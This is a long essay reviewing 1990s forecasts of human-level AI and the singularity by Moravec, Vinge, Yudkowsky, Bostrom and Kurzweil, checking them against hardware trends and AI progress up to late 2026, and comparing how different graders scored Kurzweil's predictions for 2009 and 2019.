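- **Thinking is the only thing that takes time.** If each generation of chips also takes six months to manufacture, no doubling can take less than six months. Speed then grows exponentially and never becomes infinite at any date, although it would eventually double almost four times as often as before.
- **Each doubling needs the same amount of thought.** If each needs *r* times as much as the one before, the total is 2 / (1 − *r*/2) years, provided *r* is less than 2. With *r* = 1.5 the four years become eight. With *r* = 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years, as it did when people did the work.
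- **Physics sets no limit.** Any maximum speed ends the series after a finite number of steps, though those steps might still change the world a great deal.

The argument also doesn't include a date for when machines will match human researchers. Yudkowsky estimated that date by extrapolating hardware trends. *Nanotechnology*, an e-mail he wrote on 28 November 1996 to someone *Fortune* had interviewed on the subject, includes a six-line "Quick Intro To The Singularity". He took the brain's power as 10^17 operations a second, current computers' as 10^12, and the doubling time as 18 months. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, so computers would match the brain's power in late 2021. With an 18-month doubling time, the series adds up to three years instead of four. That puts the singularity in late 2024, which he rounded to "approximately 2025".

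He told his correspondent that human history would end in less than thirty years, but also called the arguments "actually totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic because real growth runs into limits, as it does for bacteria in a dish, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think. He evidently did not regard 2025 as a precise forecast. In a message the following October, Lorrey mentioned him projecting 2008.

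### Bostrom's two bounds

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, was more careful. He defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, from scientific work to dealing with other people. This definition excludes companies, scientific communities, and the team of a person and a workstation that Vinge was willing to count.

In "How Long Before Superintelligence?", Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power as a range. His lower bound was Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second. For the upper bound, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second per connection and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Assuming that speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, he calculated that supercomputers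 would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such machines.

Bostrom and Moravec thus used the same figure of 10^14 but got dates roughly twenty years apart, because Bostrom asked when the best machine in the world would reach it and Moravec asked when a $1,000 machine would. Which question was right depended on how much people would be willing to spend on AI. Moravec told the commenter he had given the 2020 date to that a serious attempt would need hundreds of millions of dollars, and that nobody outside "a small circle of irrelevant goofballs" saw enough promise in AI to pay for it. That was true in 1998 but was a poor assumption for the decades ahead.

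Bostrom dated the software separately. He expected scientists to learn enough about the brain's learning process to imitate it in a computer, and gave "a wild guess" of fifteen years, or 2012. He also doubted that Moore's law, the steady growth in what chips can do, was a reliable guide for more than about fifteen years.

In the paper's opening summary, Bostrom promises "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will arrive in the first third of the 21st century. Many readers would take this as a forecast for 2033. In a postscript added ten years later, in 2008, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that a case against was possible too. He also told readers for the first time that, all things considered, he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50% likely.

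### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil used the same method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) but assumed faster growth in computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this by about 2020, earlier than Moravec expected one to reach his much lower figure. Starting from the personal computers of 1997, that would take nearly 28 doublings in 23 years, or one every ten months. Kurzweil thought this reasonable because he believed the doubling time was shrinking, from three years at the start of the twentieth century to about one at the end.

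He reached 2029 by allowing roughly another decade for the software, which he expected to come partly from detailed scans of the brain. His main test was the one proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the book's account of 2029, computers routinely pass apparently valid versions of this test, though people still argue over whether machines equal human intelligence in all its diversity. In 2002 he made the forecast easier to score by betting Mitch Kapor, the early Foresight donor, that a machine would pass a specified version by 2029. He gave his date of 2045 for the singularity in a 2005 book.

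### How independent were these dates?

The forecasts look more alike in a list than they were, because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Enough computing for human-level AI, for $1,000 | By 2030 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Moravec | 1995 | Robots with general human competence | 2030–2040 |
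| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | About 2025 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Enough computing for human-level AI, in home computers | Before 2030 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Enough computing for human-level AI, in supercomputers | 2004–2024 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence (a "case for", not a forecast) | By 2033 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Moravec | 1999 | Robots begin to rival human intelligence | By 2050 |

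They also shared sources. Vinge cited Moravec for the hardware trend, and Bostrom took his lower bound from Moravec. Bostrom also thanked Finney, Hanson and Sandberg, all part of the Extropian circle, for their suggestions. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that 18 of the 65 individual forecasts in one collection came from a "relatively tight-knit group of futurists" of the 1990s. Only three forecasts in the collection dated from 1971 to 1992. All three extrapolated hardware, and two were by Moravec. Its compilers had links to the same circle, so the collection may overstate the group's dominance. Still, the cluster of dates around 2025–2030 mostly shows that several people had applied one method to similar data.

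### The complaint that hardware is not software

Even a fast enough computer would need the right program to think, and Moravec assumed that researchers would know a great deal about how to write one. He allowed only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He was counting on very efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom saw that if researchers needed a complete artificial brain to study before they could work out such shortcuts, they would find them only after building human-level AI by a method that needed more computing power.

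Moravec's main argument was that better hardware had led to better software. A vision program could follow a white line at a million instructions a second, a complicated grey patch at ten million and a road at 100 million. AI had seemed to make no progress from 1960 to 1990, he argued, because its researchers used computers of about a million instructions a second throughout. Computers overall became 100,000 times more powerful in that period, but AI laboratories moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing about $10,000. Once the laboratories' computing power began to double every year, programs started to read text, recognise speech and drive cross-country.

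Hanson replied that these examples were a biased selection. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those problems obviously needed fast computers. They had worked instead on problems that seemed to need knowledge, where a program's ability depended on how many facts it contained. Hanson argued that progress on the first group of problems didn't predict progress on the second. Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in thinking they could capture intelligence by reproducing only its conscious surface. He said most of intelligence was unconscious and would need both enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether the supply of knowledge would grow as fast as hardware improved, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks might appear in extreme cases, but still thought computing power determined the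 rate of progress.

Hanson also took the argument literally. If computing power per researcher was what mattered, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would achieve full AI in year 20. With the same budget, 125 researchers would have enough computing power by year 17, and ten by year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This was sensible, but it weakened his case by making the date depend on the number of experiments as well as the speed of computers. Hanson pointed out that the model still needed an estimate of how many experiments AI would take, and nobody had one.

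The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch objected that Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, but little had come of it. He argued that the right structure was necessary as well as speed. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. A human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, while by his estimate computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of 100 million.

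Moravec expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots themselves, to learn from huge sets of examples under human supervision. Makers would then copy the finished programs into any number of cheaper machines. This part of his article has held up better than the calculation around it, because companies train and distribute AI models in roughly this way today. It also described a way for powerful hardware to produce much of the software.

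### Would progress really run away?

Yudkowsky's series drew objections as soon as he posted it to the Extropians' list in November 1996. Hanson began with "Computer power does not equal smartness." A reply that evening said it did not have to, because the argument assumed machines that already matched people, and from there only more speed was needed. Eugene Leitl, another member, disputed the starting point, writing that computer power was no longer doubling every two years because memory was hardly getting faster and chips were approaching the limits of their manufacturing process. Moravec's answer to such warnings was that engineers had published similar ones in the mid-1970s, and progress had then sped up.

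In 1998 Hanson organised a critical discussion of Vinge's singularity and contributed the most substantial objection. He argued that a mind that improves itself will make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain may be harder than the last. Similarly, students learn the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve quickly and then more slowly. Computers had made chip designers far more capable over several decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips had become harder to design. In terms of the series, Hanson's claim was that *r* was well above 1 and perhaps close to 2. The data were open to dispute, since Moravec and Kurzweil both thought the doubling time had been getting shorter.

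Hanson added that making every calculation faster cuts the cost of some kinds of production, which gives the world's output a one-time rise but doesn't by itself make it grow faster forever.

He also rejected Vinge's claim that people could no more understand what came after the singularity than goldfish can understand people. Goldfish can't understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans can reason in general terms about many kinds of mind. Bostrom objected to defining the singularity as unpredictable. He separated three claims that Vinge had combined, any of which could be true without the others: that change would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could foresee the result.

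More had no doubt that human-level AI would come eventually, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that people already had human-level intelligence and had not built anything smarter, so a machine of the same ability might not do it easily either. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. He thought the step from human-level AI to something far smarter might take years, decades or even centuries.

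These critics mostly disputed how fast events would move after human-level AI, and did not offer rival dates for its arrival. Alexander Chislenko, another Extropian, challenged the extrapolation itself. He wrote that if programmers could imitate a small insect now and had computers a million times more powerful in forty years, they might end up with "a lot of very fast insects". He had once calculated with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

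## How do the AI and singularity dates look at the end of 2026?

Every date for human-level AI or the singularity that has passed was too early. But most of the dates fall between 2029 and 2050, and these look much more plausible now than when forecasters chose them. Forecasts of computing power alone did best, and they need to be checked separately.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Outcome | Reason |
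|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1994 | Singularity | By about 2010 | Failed | AI was still weak and narrow |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Knowing enough about how the brain learns to imitate it | 2012 | Failed | Neuroscientists still don't know enough |
| Moravec, April 1998 | "AI" | About 2020 | Failed | The best programs of 2020 wrote fluently but reasoned badly |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Failed | Nobody could build one then |
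| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity | About 2025 | Failed | People still direct AI research |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Not yet due | AI is uneven and unreliable |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Not yet due | AI is superhuman in some fields only |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence (a "case for", not a forecast) | By 2033 | Not yet due | AI does not beat the best people in nearly all fields |
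| Moravec, 1995 | Robots with general human competence | 2030–2040 | Not yet due | Robots are far behind |
| Moravec, May 1998 | Humanlike competence in a $1,000 computer | About 2038 | Not yet due | The best models run in data centres |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due | AI progress has sped up but not run away |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots begin to rival human intelligence | By 2050 | Partly met | Programs rival people at much desk work, but robots don't at physical work |

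The table leaves out Moravec's two oldest dates, 1988 and about 2000, because they assumed a crash programme that nobody funded.

### Dates that have passed

Vinge's essay opened by predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Some readers treated this as a deadline, and *Deep Dive* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the thirty years were up. The best public model that year, OpenAI's GPT-4, passed many professional exams but lost track of long tasks and made elementary mistakes.

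On the ordinary meaning of its words, the forecast was wrong. A generous reader could say that the chips and methods of 2023 were already good enough and that engineers only had to use more of them, but people can say of almost any invention that the ingredients existed a few years earlier.

Vinge's more careful forecast, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, has four years left. He expected this intelligence to take over driving progress, which it has not done. A lenient judge could still say that it has arrived, because he also counted close teamwork between people and computers.

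Yudkowsky's singularity date of about 2025 has passed too. In the same e-mail he gave human history at most thirty more years, a period that ended in the last week of November 2026. He was not confident of either forecast.

Moravec's timetable for robots also slipped early. He expected robots with a reptile's abilities between 2000 and 2010, but the best-known home robot of that decade was the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that navigated largely by bumping into furniture.

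### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

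The doubling time is more certain than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

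Models also produce new mathematics. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others.

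In 1998 Moravec pointed to EQP, a program that took five weeks to prove a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. He called this only the spring of AI and told his readers to "wait until summer", so he would have been less surprised than most by AI's later progress.

AI also does much of the work of building AI. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the new code going into the company's codebase. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure.

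Anthropic was already counting about a quarter of its AI research and development as led by Claude, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Rundown AI adds that the share had been under 1% in February. To count as leading a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. Research is harder to measure than code, and some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude.

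OpenAI measures how often its agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, complete delegated research tasks without help. The Rundown AI reports that their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise may come from better choices of task.

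AI assistance seems to be speeding up AI development. METR measured Anthropic's improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR ran no controlled experiment, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the historical rate covers March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already fast.

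Yudkowsky's series began with machines that had taken over research from people. A 1.9-fold speed-up with people still in charge is an earlier stage, but it is evidence for the feedback his argument depended on.

### What is still missing

Moravec's definition is the furthest from being met because it requires robots with general human competence. AI can't reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, even though it can write new mathematical proofs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars as a notable exception.

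Moravec's timetable for robots put reasoning last, but reasoning came before most of the physical skills. His 1998 article describes the order better, comparing growing computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand–eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2048. The order has held up fairly well, except that machines could hold a conversation long before they could use their hands.

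For human-level AI without a body, the biggest gap is reliability. A 50% success rate is useful in research, where someone can check the result and try again, but most jobs require much more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at an 80% success rate. A projection from benchmark scores put the best models at 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam's central estimate for real work inside OpenAI was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes.

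The gap is probably smaller than a like-for-like comparison would show. Real assignments can be vague or impossible, and the best model in the benchmark projection may not be the one OpenAI's staff were using. Other figures from OpenAI still show very uneven performance. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

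Vinge's and Bostrom's forecasts both require AI that surpasses humans, and judgement is the ability that matters most for them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated the newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests and models from a year earlier clearly below it.

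People also still choose the direction of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people at the company still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

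AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can do has not arrived. Models have passed nearly everyone at some kinds of work but remain worse than an ordinary professional at others. Forecasts that gave a single date for human-level AI assumed that a machine's abilities would all reach that level at about the same time.

### The Turing test and the 2029 bet

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has the clearest test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported two experiments, one with students and one with paid online participants. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

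| Program | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to act as a shy young person who knew internet slang | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed more human to the judges than the actual people did, so it passed the usual short version of the test. But the result depended heavily on the persona, and five minutes is too short to learn much about a mind.

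The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is much more demanding. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the three people. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

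Ray Kurzweil's 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor is still open. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a probability of 85% on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). In July 2025, traders on the Manifold prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance of winning. Both figures predate the models of 2026.

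Kurzweil could lose the bet even if AI becomes as capable as he expected. Companies train their models to admit that they are machines, and a model that knows too much or answers too quickly gives itself away. Commenters on *AGI When?*, another prediction market, argue that nobody will train an AI to lie as well as the rules require, so Kurzweil may be most likely to win if Kapor concedes. The test measures how well a machine can pretend to be an ordinary person, which in 2002 seemed close enough to general intelligence. In The Batch's *Issue 334* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed replacing it with a test of whether a machine can do skilled professional work.

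Kurzweil did foresee arguments over whether a machine had passed the Turing test, and he expected a long period of dubious claims before one really did. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, and newspapers reported that it had passed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records that Kurzweil was unimpressed and did not claim to have won.

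### Did the hardware arrive on time?

The computing forecasts can be checked against machines that people could buy or that appeared in the rankings of the fastest supercomputers.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Date given | Reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: a $10 million supercomputer | 10^13 | Before 2010 | By 2004 | Met |
| Moravec, 1988: a $1,000 computer | 10^13 | By 2030 | About 2017 | Met |
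| Moravec, 1998: a $1,000 computer | 10^14 | 2020s | About 2025 | Met |
| Bostrom, 1998: the fastest supercomputer | 10^14 | 2004–2008 | 2005 | Met |
| Bostrom, 1998: the fastest supercomputer | 10^17 | 2015–2024 | 2018 | Met |
| Yudkowsky, 1996: the most powerful computers | 10^17 | Late 2021 | 2018 | Met |
| Kurzweil, 1999: a $1,000 computer | 2 × 10^16 | About 2020 | Not yet | Failed |

Moravec himself recorded the first of these successes in 2004. Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that did more than 10 trillion operations a second, at a cost of about six million dollars.

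Moravec's later curve also held. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, extended it to 2015 and found that it implied a price of about $1 for a billion arithmetic operations a second. She had estimated the price at about $3, which is close for a forecast made 18 years earlier. In early 2025, Nvidia launched a graphics card with a list price of $999 that does about 56 trillion operations a second. By Grace's conversion, this equals about 130 trillion of Moravec's instructions a second, slightly more than his estimate for the brain. That is 20 doublings in 28 years from his figure for a 1997 personal computer, or one about every 16 or 17 months.

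A graphics card needs a computer around it, and it is fast only when it applies the same operation to many numbers at once. It also has far too little memory for Moravec's forecast. He estimated that a brain holds the equivalent of 100 terabytes, about 6,000 times the card's 16 gigabytes.

Computing power per dollar grew more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. His figure for 2020 is about 350 times the speed of the 2025 card, and about eleven times even the 1.8 × 10^15 operations a second that Nvidia advertises for very low-precision arithmetic. At the average rate of growth since 1997, it would be about 2037 before $1,000 bought as much computing power as he estimated the brain has.

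Most of these successes come from one trend that continued, so they are weaker evidence than six independent successes would be. They also don't show whether the estimates of the brain's computing power were relevant to how much computing AI needs. Those estimates can be compared roughly with the computing that goes into present models.

Running a language model takes less computing than the forecasters expected a mind to need. Language models process text as tokens, which are fragments of words, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter (parameters are the network's adjustable numbers). A model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second therefore does about 10^13 operations a second, which is a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain and a two-thousandth of Kurzweil's.

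A brain, however, would need a long time to do as many operations as it takes to train a large model. Suppose training takes 10^26 operations, a round figure that is about five times the outside estimates for GPT-4.

| Estimate of the brain's operations per second | Time to do 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 32,000 years |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 160 years |
| 10^17 (Yudkowsky; Bostrom's upper bound) | 32 years |

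Training such a model takes about as much computing as a brain does by the age of 32 if the highest estimate of the brain's computing power is right, or as much as a thousand such brains do if Moravec's is right. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, so the comparison can't confirm any of them.

### A different route

None of the forecasters described the route that AI took. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, which its makers trained on two graphics cards sold for video games, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 Google researchers published a network design called the transformer. Companies then trained ever larger transformers to predict the next token in huge collections of text, and later rewarded them for solving problems whose answers a computer could check. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined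 index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with training that used such rewards.

| Forecaster | Expected route | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Nanocomputers built by assemblers | Conventional silicon chips were enough |
| Moravec | Robots that learn to perceive and move, then to reason | Language and reasoning came first |
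| Yudkowsky | A hand-written program that improves its own code | Researchers trained networks, which later learned to write code |
| Bostrom | Imitation of how the brain learns | Networks learn by a mathematical method not copied from the brain |
| Kurzweil | Software based partly on detailed brain scans | Scans played almost no part |

Moravec came closest. He expected makers to train programs on large computers and copy them, and he wrote that humanlike robots would probably arrive without relying on molecular or quantum computers. Bostrom was right that the machine would have to learn most of what it knew. Models that write most of their makers' code now partly match Yudkowsky's self-improving program, but he expected a modest program to become intelligent by improving itself. Instead, models had to become quite capable before they could help improve AI.

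The strangest omission from the forecasts is the source of the machine's knowledge. In a 1998 debate on the World Wide Web, Hanson asked Moravec where a thinking machine would get everything it needed to know. Much of that knowledge came from the web itself. Drexler and his friends at Xanadu had predicted a worldwide library of linked text, but when they forecast dates for AI, they did not treat that library as material a machine would learn from.

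The amount companies spend on AI was also a surprise. Moravec had thought a supercomputer too expensive to use for AI, but companies now pay for much more computing power. He had pointed out that programs can be copied, and this is why companies can spread the cost of training among millions of customers.

### Was hardware really the driver?

*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the claim that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". The history of neural networks supports this claim. Researchers popularised the main method for training them in 1986, but the networks needed another quarter of a century of faster chips and larger datasets to beat other methods at recognising images. Later gains also followed computing closely. GPT-3, in 2020, used more than a hundred times as much computing as GPT-2 had in 2019, and GPT-4 used nearly seventy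 times as much again, according to outside estimates.

A question in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* suggests a way to test the claim. If a missing insight had been holding AI back, it might have come when enough computing was already cheap, and AI would then have reached human level almost at once. Instead, AI improved step by step between 2012 and 2023 as computing grew, as Moravec's view implies. Large budgets explain part of that growth, but nobody could have afforded the same computing at 1990s prices.

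The recent record fits his view less well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict unseen code. The measure improved by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast, with no matching speed-up in the fall of computing prices.

There is also a good case that the match in dates was partly luck. A training run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days needs computers that do about 10^19 operations a second, roughly 100,000 times Moravec's estimate for the brain. At the 2025 price of graphics cards, those computers would cost well over $100 million, more than 100,000 times the $1,000 he allowed. He greatly underestimated both the computing that training would take and the money people would spend on it. His date depended on the ratio of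 the two, the price of computing, so the errors largely cancelled.

The method was also insensitive to its main input, since estimates of the brain's computing power from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second all led to dates in the first half of the 21st century. Predicting a plausible decade is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood what intelligence requires.

Hardware was probably the main constraint until the early 2020s, and the forecasters deserve credit for seeing this when many AI researchers expected to wait centuries. They had much less basis for choosing a particular year. Bostrom got both of his supercomputer dates right, but his separate guess of 2012 for the software was too early. AlexNet appeared that year, when neural networks could do very little besides label photographs.

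## How accurate were Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019?

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) forecasts human-level AI by 2029, along with hundreds of other developments, many of which can now be checked. It describes 2009 and 2019 in the present tense, on subjects from computer screens to warfare. More people have graded these forecasts than any other set from transhumanist circles, and their estimates of the share Kurzweil got right range from 7% to 94%.

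### Who graded the forecasts, and how

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran the most careful assessments. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he describes splitting the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asking for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit to grade them. Eighteen people signed up, and nine sent back a total of 531 grades. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and graded them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide".

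Armstrong asked the volunteers to consider whether a reader in 1999 who believed the statement could have profited from it. He told them not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt or mark down obvious ones. He also allowed two extra years, to the end of 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many forecasts into a ten-year format.

Of the volunteers' grades, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. One person graded all 172 statements, which heavily influenced the total, but *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that giving each volunteer equal weight made very little difference. A second group, on the site Youtopia, graded more harshly, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Its members chose which statements to grade, and most statements received only one grade. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous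 AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the book as one of five case studies.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he called for volunteers and asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019, ignoring the effects of COVID-19. This time 34 people returned 3,078 grades, and 24 of them graded every statement, so the result is much more reliable than the earlier one. The grades were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

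These percentages count individual grades rather than forecasts. The programmer Dan Luu averaged the grades for each statement and found that only three of the 105 were closest to "true", while 32 were closest to "false". The volunteers agreed on far more failures than clear successes.

Kurzweil's own scores are far higher. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie reports that in January 2010 Kurzweil claimed 102 of his 108 forecasts for 2009 were correct or "essentially correct". By October he had found 39 more forecasts in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil rated 115 of the 147 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, for a rate of 86%.

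In 2022, Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts strictly as written and found only 4 of 59 gradable forecasts correct, or 7%. Counting three borderline ones as correct would raise the score to 11%. Peter Diamandis, who had founded a training institute with Kurzweil, had cited the same list in support of the 86% figure.

| Grader | Forecasts graded | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
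| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The "right" column includes forecasts that graders called weakly true or essentially correct. Luu's list also mixes ten-year and twenty-year forecasts and includes a few from an earlier book, so the 7% and 86% figures cover different sets of forecasts.

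Most of the remaining gap comes from how generously the grader interprets the forecasts. Kurzweil had forecast that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct, citing among other evidence a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also forecast that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct after counting the phone, camera, printer and other machines around someone at a desk, and added that chips with several processors would soon take the total past twelve.

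Rennie noticed that Kurzweil accused critics of reading him too literally but defended other forecasts on their exact wording. When a critic said that displays built into glasses had not arrived, Kurzweil answered that he had never said they would be common. He was right about the wording, but a forecast that comes true as soon as a few people own the product is not worth much.

One reader of Armstrong's first trial suggested measuring the effect of vague wording by giving some graders Kurzweil's statements and others the same statements with the meaning reversed. If the percentages who agreed with each version added up to more than 100%, vague wording would account for some of the agreement.

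### Grading one forecast several ways

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers with high-resolution screens would range in size from "rings and pins and credit cards" up to a thin book. *Claim Chowder* (2009), a Rad Geek People's Daily blog post that reprints most of the chapter, has the full sentence. The forecast has four parts that could come true separately.

| Size of computer | End of 2009 | With three years' grace |
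|---|---|---|
| Thin book | True | True |
| Credit card | True, roughly | True |
| Pin | False | True, with Apple's clip-on iPod of 2010 |
| Ring | False | False |

The forecast scores 0% if the whole claim has to be true, because nobody was selling a ring with a high-resolution screen. If each part is scored separately, it gets 50% for 2009, or 75% with three extra years allowed. Kurzweil called the forecast essentially correct and counted it as a success, which makes its score 100%. Luu marked a shorter version false and thought that only the book-sized computers existed, which would reduce the part-by-part score to 25%. Smart rings are now on sale, but most have no screen, so the whole claim is still false in December 2026.

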